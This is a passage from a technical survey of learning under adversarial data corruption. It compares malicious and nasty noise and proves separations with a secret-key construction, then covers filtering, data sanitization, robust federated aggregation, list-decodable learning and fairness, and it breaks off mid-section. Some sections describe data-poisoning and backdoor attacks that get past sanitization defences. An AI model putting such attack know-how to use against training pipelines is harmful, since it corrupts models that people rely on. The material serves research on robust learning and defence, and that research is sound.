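The percentages are the probabilities that the learner gets no genuine example of the group when the adversary does all it can to erase it. For the 0.8% group, subsampling makes erasure more likely. In a sample of 1,000, the group sometimes has more than ten members, which exceeds the adversary's fixed budget. In a set of a million, the group has about 8,000 members, so a budget of 10,000 is always enough.

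The same distinction affects whether keeping training data secret helps against poisoning. Canonne and colleagues suggest secrecy as a possible partial defence, since an adversary who cannot see the data has to commit in advance. But Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that hiding a dataset does not make learning much more robust. Both views are consistent with the mathematics, because a gap between n and n^(4/3) examples can matter in practice and still count as small in a theorem that ignores polynomial factors.

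Hiding the sample from the adversary does not protect a group with p ≤ η if the adversary can still control which kinds of data reach the learner. For example, a faulty filter that discards every email in one language erases that group without anyone looking at the training set. Knowledge of the sample therefore matters little for erasure, and a later proof relating malicious noise to nasty noise uses the theorem to disregard that knowledge.

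## When chosen corruptions defeat efficient learning

ERM withstands nasty noise for any class of finite VC dimension, but it may have to compare every function in the class. If each function depends on a secret 100-bit string, there are about 10³⁰ functions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. An efficient learner must finish in time polynomial in d, which in this section is the number of bits that describe an instance.

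In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Symposium on Discrete Algorithms, 2026), Blanc and colleagues compared efficient learning under the two kinds of noise. They found that when a learner must work for every distribution, any class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate η, with only about η added to the error. But when the learner needs to work for just one known distribution, an efficient learner may withstand malicious noise while every efficient learner fails under nasty noise at a far lower rate.

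### Why the two kinds of noise are equivalent when the distribution is unknown

Suppose an efficient learner guarantees an error of τ under malicious noise at rate η, whatever the distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that the same learner, run on part of a larger sample, has an error of at most about

τ(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at rate η. They first prove this for TV noise, where the adversary commits in advance to a distribution D′ within distance η of the clean one:

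1. Split D′ into two parts. The adversary moved at most a share η of the probability, so D′ is a mixture of genuine examples, with weight 1 − η, and the adversary's examples, with weight η.
2. Treat the genuine part as a clean distribution in its own right, and call it D_kept. All its labels are correct, and only the frequencies of the instances differ from those in D. Relative to D_kept, the adversary has removed nothing and has only added examples, as in Huber contamination.
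3. Apply the learner's guarantee to D_kept. A malicious adversary can imitate Huber contamination by drawing a false example whenever its coin lands heads. The learner withstands malicious noise on every distribution, so its error on D_kept is at most τ.
4. Return to D, which consists of D_kept with weight 1 − η and the removed part with weight η. The guarantee does not cover the removed part, so assume that the learner gets all of it wrong. This gives τ(1 − η) + η.

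If the adversary erases a group with 2% of the probability mass, for example, the learner's accuracy guarantee still holds on the other 98%, but the learner may be wrong about the whole group.

The formula agrees with the optimal error rates given earlier. The best randomized learner for malicious noise has τ = ½ · η/(1 − η). Multiplying by 1 − η leaves η/2, and adding η gives 3η/2, or 3% when η = 2%. No learner can achieve a lower error rate for classes of large VC dimension, so no general conversion can add less than η. For deterministic hypotheses, τ = η/(1 − η), and the same steps give 2η, the limit that Bshouty and colleagues proved.

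The next step, from TV noise to nasty noise, uses Blanc and Valiant's subsampling theorem. The learner collects m examples and runs on a random n of them. The theorem assumes a fixed limit on corruptions, but under nasty noise their number follows a binomial distribution and sometimes exceeds its mean. The excess averages at most about √m examples, and the chance that any of them enters the subsample is at most n/√m + n/m. With n = 1,000 and m = 10¹², this bound is about 0.1%.

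The conversion takes polynomial time but needs samples as large as those in the subsampling theorem. Co-author Yizhi Huang told Columbia University's *Voices of CS* that theorists are mostly happy with a polynomial increase, but that in practice it could require far more data.

### Boosting and low rates of noise

The equivalence extends two general methods from malicious noise to nasty noise. One is boosting, which Freund and Schapire developed to turn a weak learner, whose predictions are only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. A boosting algorithm runs the weak learner many times, giving more weight after each run to the examples that the previous hypotheses got wrong, and then combines all the hypotheses.

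Good hypotheses often get false examples wrong, so boosting can concentrate on those examples. Servedio's 2003 smooth boosting algorithm limits this by capping each example's weight at about 1/ε times the average, where ε is the target error. If the weak learner withstands malicious noise at rate η, the boosted learner withstands a rate of order ηε, because at that rate the cap keeps the total weight of the false examples to order η. With η = 10% and ε = 1%, the boosted learner withstands a rate of about 0.1%, ignoring constants. By the equivalence, it can be converted to withstand nasty noise at a rate of the same order, even if the weak learner is only known to withstand malicious noise.

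The other method starts from a learner designed for clean data. If it uses m examples, it can withstand any kind of noise at a rate far below 1/m, because its sample will probably contain no false examples. Kearns and Li showed how to withstand malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m, provided this is not above the order of the target error. They run the learner on enough samples that at least one is probably clean, then test the resulting hypotheses on further data.

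If a sample has m = 1,000 examples and the corruption rate is η = ln(1,000)/1,000, or about 0.69%, the sample contains about seven false examples on average, but about one sample in 1,000 contains none. After 5,000 runs, the learner has almost certainly had at least one clean sample.

This argument does not carry over directly to nasty noise, because a sample without false examples may still be unrepresentative. At a noise rate of 0.69%, the adversary could erase a group with mass 0.5% from the whole dataset, and no sample drawn from that dataset would contain a genuine member of the group. The equivalence still gives a learner that withstands nasty noise at a rate of the same order, (log m)/m.

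### A secret key in the labels

In step 3 of the proof, the learner has to work on D_kept as well as on D. A learner designed only for the uniform distribution is not guaranteed to do so, and Blanc and colleagues show that the equivalence then fails. For any ratio r, however large, they construct a concept class and a rate η such that, under the uniform distribution, an efficient learner achieves high accuracy with malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient learner achieves even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r.

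The result relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and they can be used to build pseudorandom functions. Anyone with a pseudorandom function's secret key can compute its outputs quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs from random bits.

The domain has two parts:

- In the **value part**, a pseudorandom function determines the labels.
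- In the **key part**, the labels spell out the information needed to find that function's key. The key part consists of equal blocks, one for each bit of a codeword. Every instance in a block has the same label, positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0.

On clean data, a learner reads the codeword from the key part, works out the key and uses it to predict the labels in the value part. Without the key, it can at best label all of the key part and half of the value part correctly, which gives an accuracy of 50.5% if the key part makes up 1% of the domain. The parameters printed in the paper make the key part about half of the domain, which would raise the limit to about 75%. This error does not affect the theorem, because a smaller key part restores the 51% limit and still allows any ratio r.

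### A codeword with few ones

The two adversaries damage the codeword in different ways. Suppose it has ten bits and must be one of these five words, each of which contains two 1s:

- 1100000000
- 0011000000
- 0000110000
- 0000001100
- 0000000011

The true codeword is 0011000000, and each block has about 100 examples in a clean sample. The table shows what the learner can read after different attacks.

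| Attack | Corruptions | What the learner reads | Codewords that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0011000000 | 1 |
| Nasty noise relabels both positive blocks | 200 | 0000000000 | 5 |
| Malicious noise contradicts the same two blocks | 200 | 00??000000 | 1 |
| Malicious noise contradicts four blocks | 400 | 00????0000 | 2 |

The nasty adversary relabels the 200 positive examples in the key part as negative, which leaves ten 0s. It could have produced the same ten 0s from any of the five codewords, so the key part contains no information about which one is correct. Knowing the distribution does not help the learner, because every block still has its proper size. In this small example, ten 0s is not a valid codeword, so the learner can tell that something is wrong but not how to repair it.

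The malicious adversary can add false examples but cannot remove genuine ones. The learner knows the distribution, so it expects about 100 genuine examples in each block, all with the same label. If only one label appears that often, it must be the correct one. If both do, the learner marks the bit with a question mark. The learner therefore never reads a wrong bit, however many false examples the adversary adds.

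With two question marks, 0011000000 is the only codeword that has 0s in the eight legible positions. With four, 0000110000 also fits, so the learner has two candidates. It derives a key from each and checks which resulting function fits the examples in the value part. The learner can easily tell them apart because the wrong key gives the wrong label about half the time.

The question marks are erasures in the coding theorist's sense, which the decoder can see, unlike the erasure of a group.

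### How the gap grows

In the full construction, the codewords are much longer and only a small share q of their bits are 1s. The nasty adversary needs to relabel a share q of the key part. An efficient decoder can recover a short list of candidates even when the share of question marks is close to

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

the binary entropy of q. The malicious adversary needs about one false example for every genuine one to turn a bit into a question mark, so the ratio between the two critical noise rates is close to H(q)/q.

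When q is 1%, this ratio is about 8. If the key part also makes up 1% of the domain, a nasty adversary needs a corruption rate of 0.01%, while the learner withstands malicious noise at rates up to about 0.08%. At a rate of 0.08%, the learner's error is at most about 4η, or 0.32%.

The ratio has no upper limit, so the theorem rules out any fixed ratio that holds for all classes. But the ratio grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so it is very large only at extremely low noise rates. It is about 11 when q is 0.1%, and reaches 100 when q is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰. The printed proof sets the nasty rate at 2^(−8r), which is about 10⁻²⁴ for r = 10. At that rate, an adversary would corrupt on average one in about 10²⁴ examples.

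To find a suitable code, Blanc and colleagues take a random linear code and discard every codeword with too many 1s. The remaining codewords are not random enough to use directly as keys, since a pseudorandom function is secure only if its key looks uniformly random. An algorithm called a seeded extractor therefore combines the codeword with a short random seed to produce an almost uniform key. The seed has only about log d bits, so the learner can try every seed for each candidate codeword.

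### Why the failure is computational

The nasty adversary leaves the value part untouched, and the examples there still determine the function. A learner with unlimited time could try every codeword and seed and choose the function that makes the fewest mistakes. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and its error would be at most about 2η plus the usual sampling error. The adversary removes only the information that let an efficient learner avoid this search.

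The construction resembles the one for distribution learning in which a single point identifies the whole distribution. In both cases, a very small part of the data lets the learner work out the rest. But in distribution learning, no amount of computing time can make up for a missing identifying point. Here, the positive blocks make up about 0.01% of the domain, and relabelling them leaves an efficient learner wrong on nearly half of the domain, while a slower learner would avoid this error.

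The class is consistent with the equivalence for unknown distributions, because no efficient learner that must work for every distribution can learn it under malicious noise. In the ten-bit example, if the distribution never produces instances from the third and fourth blocks, a malicious adversary can fill them with 200 negative examples, and the learner reads ten 0s, as it does under nasty noise. This attack fails under the uniform distribution because the adversary cannot remove the genuine positive examples.

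### Ignoring contradictory examples

The learner for the secret-key class treats contradictory labels as evidence that the adversary has corrupted a block. Many other algorithms don't use this evidence. Blanc and colleagues say that an algorithm ignores contradictory examples (ICE) if its output stays the same when someone adds two copies of an instance to the data, one labeled positive and one labeled negative. For example, an algorithm that uses only averages of the form g(x)y, where y is +1 or −1, has this property because the two copies contribute g(x) and −g(x), which cancel.

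For efficient ICE algorithms, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two. If such an algorithm withstands malicious noise at rate η on some known distribution, it can be converted into an efficient learner that withstands nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c < 1/2, on the same distribution and with almost the same error.

To see why, consider a malicious adversary with η = 2% and a sample of 100,000. About 98,000 examples are genuine and 2,000 are under the adversary's control. Suppose a nasty adversary with a rate of 1% would replace 980 of those 98,000 genuine examples. The malicious adversary can produce the same effect:

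1. It uses 980 false examples to contradict the 980 genuine ones that the nasty adversary would remove. The algorithm ignores both halves of each pair.
2. It uses another 980 to add the nasty adversary's replacements.
3. It turns the remaining 40 into 20 contradictory pairs, which have no effect.

The remaining dataset is exactly the one the nasty adversary would have produced. Since the algorithm withstands every malicious adversary at 2%, it also withstands this nasty one at 1%. The full proof keeps the nasty rate slightly below half the malicious rate to allow for chance variation in the number of corruptions. It also uses subsampling to give the malicious adversary knowledge of the whole sample.

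An algorithm that ignores contradictions therefore cannot achieve the large ratios of the secret-key construction. In the ten-bit example, a malicious adversary can make it read ten 0s by adding 200 negative examples to each of the two positive blocks, a total of 400 false examples and twice as many as the nasty adversary needs. The learner that counts both labels would instead mark the two bits with question marks.

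### Why the factor of two is tight

Blanc and colleagues prove that no constant above one half would work in place of the factor of two, again assuming that one-way functions exist. Their second construction also has a key part and a value part, but its code can be decoded efficiently even when nearly half the bits are wrong. The decoder again produces a short list of candidates, and the learner tests them on the data.

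Suppose that the key part makes up 0.5% of the domain and has 50 blocks. A clean sample of a million examples then has about 5,000 in the key part, or 100 in each block. Compare nasty noise at 0.3% with malicious noise at 0.4%:

- The nasty adversary has 3,000 corruptions. It uses about 2,500 of them to replace half the examples in each block with contradictory versions of the other half. Both labels are then equally common in every block, and the key part no longer reveals anything about the key. An efficient learner can achieve an accuracy of at most about 50.25%.
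- The malicious adversary has 4,000 false examples to set against nearly 5,000 genuine ones. The correct labels keep an overall majority in the key part, and a learner that ignores contradictions can use this to recover the key.

The learner picks each block's bit at random, with probabilities that depend on the difference between the number of examples for 0 and the number for 1. If it took a majority vote instead, the adversary could reverse the bit of a block with 100 genuine examples by adding 101 false ones, and 4,000 false examples would be enough to reverse 39 of the 50 bits. With the random choice, 101 false examples make the learner pick the wrong bit with a probability just above one half. To make it pick the wrong bit every time, the adversary would have to add about 200 false examples to that block.

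Each false example can therefore add only about 1/200 to the expected number of wrong bits. With 4,000 false examples, about 20 of the 50 bits, or 40%, are wrong on average. With enough blocks, the actual share will almost certainly be close to this, and the decoder can recover the key. The learner's final error is then at most about 8η, or 3.2%.

### How a held-out test set can fail

Several of these proofs require a way to make a learner succeed more reliably, which is routine on clean data. If each run fails with probability 10%, the learner can run on six separate samples, and the chance that all six runs fail is one in a million. It then tests the six hypotheses on held-out examples and keeps the most accurate one.

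Under nasty noise, the adversary sees all the data before the learner splits it into training samples and a test set. Its corruptions in one training sample can depend on the other samples and on the test set, so the training runs are no longer independent, and a good test score may be weak evidence of accuracy. Blanc and colleagues give an example in which the usual method fails completely.

The concept class in this example has only two functions, one that labels everything positive and one that labels everything negative. Besides ordinary instances, the domain contains special ones that never occur in clean data, each of which encodes a list of ordinary instances. The learner works as follows:

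1. It finds the majority label in its training sample.
2. With probability of about 95%, it outputs the function that gives this label to everything.
3. Otherwise it outputs a faulty hypothesis. It looks for a special instance in its sample, gives the majority label to the instances on that instance's list, and gives the opposite label to almost everything else.

The learner has an expected error of at most about 5%, even under nasty noise. But the adversary can see the whole dataset, including the future test examples, and plant copies of a special instance whose list contains every instance in the data. The faulty hypotheses then score 100% on the test set. They are wrong on at least 99% of fresh data, because the domain has 100 times as many ordinary instances as the dataset has examples.

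The learner cannot use the test set to tell a faulty hypothesis from a correct one. If it breaks ties at random, it outputs a faulty one about 5% of the time, regardless of the number of runs or the size of the test set. Splitting the data at random doesn't help, because the list covers every possible split. The adversary doesn't need a false label, since the special instances have the same label as everything else.

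This learner is contrived, but a test set taken from a poisoned dataset can also fail in a more ordinary way. If the adversary has erased a group from the whole dataset, neither the training set nor the test set includes it, so the test cannot reveal mistakes on that group.

### Making success more likely without a test set

Blanc and colleagues solve the problem by leaving out the test. Their method shuffles the data, divides it into k groups and runs the learner on each to get k hypotheses. For every prediction, it picks one of these hypotheses at random and uses its answer, so the method's error is the average of the k hypotheses' errors. In the example above, this gives an error of about 5% nearly every time, whereas choosing by test score gives an error of at least 99% in about one case out of twenty.

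The method works because shuffling limits what the adversary can coordinate. The clean versions of the k groups are independent samples, and the numbers of corruptions in the groups are independent of one another. The adversary controls only how these numbers are matched to the samples. For example, it could give the most corruptions to the most easily damaged samples.

Suppose it could use this freedom to push the average error well above the learner's expected error once in a million times, with k = 10,000 groups. Take one of the datasets where this happens and pick a group from it at random. Although such datasets are very rare, the group's clean sample has almost the same distribution as an ordinary sample. If δ is the probability of the rare event, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most

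√(ln(1/δ)/(2k)),

which is about 2.6% here. The same bound applies to the number of corruptions in the group. An adversary attacking a single run of the learner could therefore match samples with corruptions in almost the same way, and would cause almost as much error. The learner's guarantee for a single run rules this out if the average error exceeds its expected error by more than about 5 percentage points.

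In general, the number of groups must be of order ln(1/δ)/s², where s is the extra error allowed, so the data requirement grows only logarithmically with 1/δ. The result holds for any learner and any distribution, known or unknown.

The drawback of this step is that it makes the final hypothesis randomized. In the distribution-independent case, the conversion from malicious to nasty noise can preserve deterministic hypotheses if it skips the step, but the amount of data needed then grows polynomially with 1/δ. Whether a learner can have both a deterministic hypothesis and the slower growth is an open question.

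### Natural classes

The secret-key class would not arise in practice, and Blanc and colleagues call it "artificial". Huang told Columbia University that natural functions may not be much harder to learn under nasty noise than under malicious noise, even when the distribution is fixed. The theorem shows only that a general proof of this would have to use some property of the concept class or the algorithm.

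Ignoring contradictions is one such property, but it restricts the algorithm. Blanc and colleagues also want to find a natural condition on the concept class itself under which any efficient learner for malicious noise could be converted into one for nasty noise. They also ask whether an algorithm can do better on some natural class by using contradictions than by ignoring them.

Huang links the two kinds of noise to how people collect data. Malicious noise resembles the corruption in a dataset assembled from many sources, some of them hostile, because a hostile source can add false data but can't remove what the reliable ones supply. Nasty noise resembles the corruption in a dataset from a single source that selectively withholds or changes records. He cautions that the PAC model assumes independent draws from one distribution, an assumption most real data don't satisfy.

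## Filtering out corruption without losing rare groups

The secret-key class shows that efficient learners cannot withstand nasty noise on every class, but they can withstand it on many natural classes if they have a description of what clean data should look like. A common method is a filter, which deletes points that would be very rare in clean data and trains on the rest. A filter can delete every genuine example of a small group even when it protects the learner's average accuracy.

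### One filter, step by step

Many efficient learners fit a polynomial to the labels +1 and −1, then predict positive wherever the polynomial exceeds a cut-off. This works when the adversary can change only the labels. If the adversary can replace whole examples, one false point can ruin the fit, because a polynomial can take very large values far from the rest of the data.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, remove such points with a filter. It compares the corrupted dataset with a reference sample, which consists of trustworthy unlabelled instances from the clean distribution:

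1. Take all polynomials up to a chosen degree whose average absolute value on the reference sample is small. Delete any data point at which one of them is extremely large.
2. Find the polynomial p with the largest average over the remaining data. If this average is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the lowest threshold τ at which the share of data points with |p(x)| > τ is at least R times the share of reference points, plus a small allowance.
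4. Delete all data points with |p(x)| > τ and return to step 2.

This filter enforces bounded variance, among other properties. The square of a point's position along any direction is a polynomial of degree 2, so the filter can stop only when the average square in every direction is at most 2R times its value in the reference sample.

Suppose each of 100,000 points is a single number x, and clean data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A nasty adversary with η = 2% replaces 2,000 random points with the number 40, which raises the average of x² from 1 to about 33. With R = 10, the limit on this average is 20, so the filter detects a violation. About 2.2% of the data lie more than 3.06 from zero, compared with 0.22% of clean points. The filter deletes all points beyond that distance, which removes all 2,000 false points and about 217 genuine ones.

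When there is a violation, the filter can always find a threshold where the share of data points above it is at least R times the reference share. The average of a positive quantity is the area under the curve showing the share of points above each threshold. If the data's share were below R times the reference share at every threshold, the data's average would be below R times the reference average, and there would be no violation.

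The same ratio limits how many good points the filter deletes. The genuine points are a sample from the clean distribution, minus those the adversary removed, so their share above τ is at most about the share in the reference sample. At most about one in R of the deleted points can therefore be genuine. Klivans and colleagues prove that, over all rounds,

(genuine points deleted) ≤ (all points deleted)/R + εn/2,

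where the last term mostly covers step 1. A larger R spares more genuine points but also tolerates larger violations. In the example, R = 2 would lower the threshold to 2.33 and delete about 1,920 genuine points.

Some false points survive the filter, but they can no longer do much harm. Every polynomial in the family has a small average on the filtered data, so only a few of the remaining points can have values large enough to distort the fit.

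### What efficient learners can guarantee

With this filter, Klivans and colleagues achieve an error of 2η + ε under nasty noise, which is the limit for deterministic hypotheses. They assume that low-degree polynomials approximate the functions in the class well, and that polynomials rarely take values far above their average under the clean distribution. Normal distributions and strings of independent random bits meet the second condition. For a fixed ε, the running times match the best known for noise in the labels alone.

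A randomized hypothesis can do better. Blanc had shown that a learner that knows the distribution can reach an error of η + ε, but had left open how to do so efficiently. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, solved this problem with an ERM oracle:

1. In each round, the learner has a weighted mixture of functions from the class and uses their majority vote as a hypothesis.
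2. For each function c, the excess is the hypothesis's error against c minus the share of the data that the adversary must have corrupted if c were the target. A lemma of Blanc's implies that the average excess over the mixture is at most ε.
3. The learner uses the oracle to find a function with a large excess in the rounds so far, and adds weight to it.
4. After enough rounds, no function has an average excess much above ε. This includes the target, although the learner does not know which function that is.
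5. For each prediction, the final hypothesis picks a round at random and uses its majority vote.

An ERM oracle can be slow, because finding the function with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in the worst case. This is true even for halfspaces, which label an instance positive if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. Klivans and colleagues therefore also give a version without an oracle, which runs a new filter in every round. Apart from a small initial loss, these filters delete no more genuine points than false ones. For halfspaces in d dimensions under a normal distribution, the running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), so for ε = 10% the exponent is of order 100. One of their more general results, for uniformly random bits, relies on a theorem that OpenAI published in 2026 and that they have not verified.

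Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) avoid such large exponents in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*. Their algorithm learns halfspaces on uniformly random strings of d bits in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. But its error bound is much weaker, at η^(1/c) + ε for some constant c, ignoring constant factors. For noise in the labels alone they give c = 25, which they say may be improvable. With that value, the bound falls to 10% only when the noise rate is about 10⁻²⁵, and at η = 2% it is above 50%, which is no better than guessing.

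Some common algorithms tolerate nasty noise without any filter. In *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) studied ID3, C4.5 and CART, which build a decision tree by repeatedly choosing the split that best separates the labels. If every split beats guessing by a margin γ on the examples that reach it, these algorithms achieve error ε at corruption rates up to order εγ. For γ = 10% and ε = 5%, that is about 0.5%, ignoring constants. At slightly higher rates, an adversary can force the tree to a size exponential in the number of features.

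Decision tree algorithms have this tolerance because they choose splits using averages, which a few false examples can change only slightly. The guarantee is mainly theoretical, since the bound on the tree's size is of order exp(1/(γ²ε²)), or about e^40,000 in this example. The guarantee also covers only average error, not the error within a small group.

### How a filter can finish an erasure

A malicious adversary cannot erase a group itself, but it can make a filter do so.

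Take the filter from the example, with R = 2, and add a genuine group with mass 0.5% at x = 100. The reference sample includes the group in its proper proportion. With η = 2%, a malicious adversary leaves about 490 of the 500 members in the training set and adds 2,000 false examples at the same place. The average of x² is now about 250, compared with 51 in the reference sample, so it exceeds the limit of 2R = 4 times the reference value. The filter deletes everything more than 2.44 from zero:

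| Examples | Before the filter | Deleted | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Genuine, rare group | 490 | 490 | 0 |
| Genuine, everyone else | 97,510 | about 1,430 | about 96,080 |

The filter deleted more false examples than genuine ones, as its guarantee requires, but it also erased the rare group. It removed only 1.5% of everyone else's examples, so the average error barely changed.

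With R = 10, the filter would not remove any points, because the average of x² would have risen only about fivefold. The 490 genuine examples would remain, outnumbered by 2,000 false ones. An ordinary learner might still get the group wrong, but someone who later obtained trustworthy labels could find the genuine examples.

A filter without a reference sample can erase a group even when nobody has attacked the data. Suppose a rule deletes the 5% of points farthest from the centre of a dataset of 100,000. If a group that makes up 1% of the data is among those points, the rule deletes all 1,000 of its members, whereas deleting 5% at random would leave about 950. The rule has the same effect as an adversary that chooses which examples to remove.

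### The limits of data sanitization

Data sanitization is the deletion of suspicious training examples. Common rules delete points that are far from the centre of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, or hard for a model to fit.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such rules. Older attacks did not get past them, but attacks designed to evade them did. With 3% false data added, these attacks raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The 21-point increase on Enron is seven times the share of added data, far more than the theoretical filters would allow. Those filters require knowledge of the clean distribution, which nobody has for email.

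Later defences were based on how a model learns each example, or on a few trusted examples. Many target backdoors, where the attacker teaches a model to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a hidden trigger. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found that existing defences failed when a dataset contained several backdoors at once. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attacks still succeeded 64% of the time on average.

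Their own defence, BaDLoss, lowered this to 8%. It tracks how well the model fits each example during training and compares that record with those of 250 trusted examples. It then discards the 40% of examples whose records differ most and trains a new model on the rest. Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 data was poisoned, so at least four fifths of the discarded examples were genuine.

Alex and colleagues warn that these losses may fall most heavily on minority classes, though they did not measure this. One possible reason is the small number of trusted examples. If the 250 examples are a random sample, a group that makes up 1% of the data will have two or three members among them on average, and a group that makes up 0.2% will have none about 61% of the time. BaDLoss scores each example by its distance from the 50 nearest trusted ones, so the scores for both groups would depend mainly on trusted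 examples from other groups.

### Measured effects on minority groups

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured how much sanitization harms small groups. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds. Most birds appear against their usual background, and the smallest group is water birds on land. The other, CelebA, contains photographs of faces labelled as blond or not blond, and its smallest group is blond men.

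The defence EPIc repeatedly deletes examples whose effect on the model during training is unlike that of any others. In tests, it deleted minority examples along with the poisoned ones. In one comparison, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 55% when the minority examples stayed in the training set and 41% when they were removed. Across the experiments, an effective defence lowered accuracy on the minority group by up to 15%.

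Methods designed to help minority groups have the opposite problem. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, assumes that the examples it gets wrong belong to minority groups, and repeats those examples when training a second model. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues added mislabelled images containing a backdoor trigger to Waterbirds, and JTT selected the following shares for repetition:

| Examples | Share that JTT repeated |
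|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 98.5% |
| Water birds on land (smallest group) | 94.6% |
| Land birds on water (second-smallest group) | 36.9% |
| Large groups | 5.0% |

In some experiments, repeating the poisoned examples raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that no rule based only on how badly a model fits an example can distinguish poisoned examples from genuine minority ones. Combining a defence with JTT or a similar method did not help, because a strict defence deleted the minority examples before the method could repeat them, and a lenient one left poisoned examples for it to repeat. The experimental results come from two image datasets, with three runs of each experiment, and may not hold for other kinds of data.

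The same problem arises in federated learning, where hospitals or other clients train a shared model without pooling their records. Each client sends an update, and a coordinator combines them. To limit the influence of a malicious client, the coordinator can take the median of the updates instead of the average. Suppose nine hospitals send the value 0 for some parameter and a tenth sends 10. The average is 1 and the median is 0. The median is the right result if the tenth hospital is malicious, but if that hospital is the only one that treats a rare condition, the median discards what the model could have learned from its patients.

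Robust aggregation can also help a minority, especially if the attack harms the minority most. In an experiment in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), the score for detecting the minority class, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.722 without an attack. An attack reduced it to 0.030 when the coordinator averaged the updates, but only to 0.393 with robust aggregation. The minority here is a label the model has to predict. A small group within a label could fare differently, because a model can detect the label well and still miss that group.

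By contrast, *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a "fairness collapse" on a network-security dataset when the coordinator used medians. The system also added random noise for privacy, so the median may not be the only cause.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that most tests of robust aggregation use 20 to 100 artificial clients, while real medical collaborations may involve only a few hospitals. Krum, a rule that selects updates close to one another, needs at least five clients to withstand a single faulty one, so it cannot protect a collaboration of four hospitals.

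### Returning several answers

A filter produces only one version of the data. If false examples outnumber a small group, it may keep the false examples instead of the group, or delete both. A list-decodable learner instead returns several candidate answers, with a guarantee that at least one is good. The decoder in the secret-key construction also returned a list of candidates.

*Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to data from several groups, each with its own mean. Group i makes up a share wᵢ of the corrupted data, and the adversary's outliers make up a share η. The learner knows neither η nor the wᵢ, only a lower limit w_low on the size of the groups it has to find. It must return a list that includes a good estimate of every group's mean.

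**Why the list must exceed the number of groups.** Suppose there are two genuine groups, with 89% and 1% of the data, and 10% of the data are outliers. The adversary can arrange the outliers into ten false groups that have the same size and shape as the small genuine one but different means. The data then contain eleven small groups, and nothing in the data shows which one is genuine. A list of two means would probably leave it out, so the learner has to return all twelve. In general, for k genuine groups, the list needs about

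k + η/(smallest wᵢ)

entries. Dmitriev and colleagues' algorithm returns at most k + O(η/w_low).

**How accurate each mean is.** Suppose that each group follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and that the means are far enough apart, by at least a constant times √log(1/w_low). The error for group i is then of order

√log((wᵢ + η)/wᵢ).

The error for a given group depends on how much the outliers outnumber it, and grows slowly as the group shrinks. No algorithm can improve on this order of error for groups smaller than the share of outliers. For groups much larger than that share, the error is roughly proportional to η/wᵢ, the outliers' share of the data divided by the group's.

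Earlier methods could also find small groups, but they treated every group as if it had the minimum size, which made the estimates for large groups unnecessarily poor. The table compares the two approaches for the example above, with w_low = 1%. It leaves out constant factors, so only the comparison between the columns is meaningful.

| | Earlier method | Dmitriev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error for the 89% group | 2.1 | 0.3 |
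| Error for the 1% group | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Length of the list | 100 | 12 |

The algorithm first splits the data into sets, which may overlap, each containing at most one genuine group and few points from the others, so points from other groups no longer count as outliers. Within each set, a list-decodable method for a single mean estimates the group's size, which the algorithm uses to estimate the mean more accurately. If the set has few outliers, a standard robust estimator improves the result further. The algorithm also filters out surplus candidates to keep the list short.

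The list does not show which candidates are genuine, so choosing among the eleven small groups requires outside information, such as a few trustworthy examples of the rare group. The method also estimates means and does not assign labels, so it does not by itself produce a classifier.

A list of candidate means can preserve a group even when false examples outnumber its genuine ones, but only if enough genuine examples remain. Dmitriev and colleagues assume that the adversary only adds data and that every group keeps a share of at least w_low. If outliers make up η = 2% of the data, they can imitate 20 groups of 0.1% each or 200 groups of 0.01% each, so the list has to grow as the surviving group shrinks. If a nasty adversary or a filter has removed every member of a group, the data contain no information about its mean, and the list can include that mean only by luck.

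## Guarantees for a particular group or prediction

Most of the guarantees so far limit only the average error, which can stay low while a learner mislabels a whole group. Stronger guarantees would cover each group separately, or even each prediction. Much of the work on groups comes from research on fairness, where a protected attribute such as gender or race defines each group.

### Two measures of unfairness

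Suppose a model decides who gets a loan. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) studied two fairness conditions for a population with two groups. Demographic parity requires the model to accept the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to accept the same share of each group's members with a positive label, meaning those who would repay the loan.

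A model's unfairness is the difference between the two shares. A model that accepts 60% of one group and 45% of the other has an unfairness of 15 percentage points under demographic parity. Konstantinov and Lampert measure both unfairness and error on the clean distribution. A model that makes no mistakes satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts every positive member of both groups. But it violates demographic parity if one group has a larger share of positive members than the other.

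### How false examples make a model unfair

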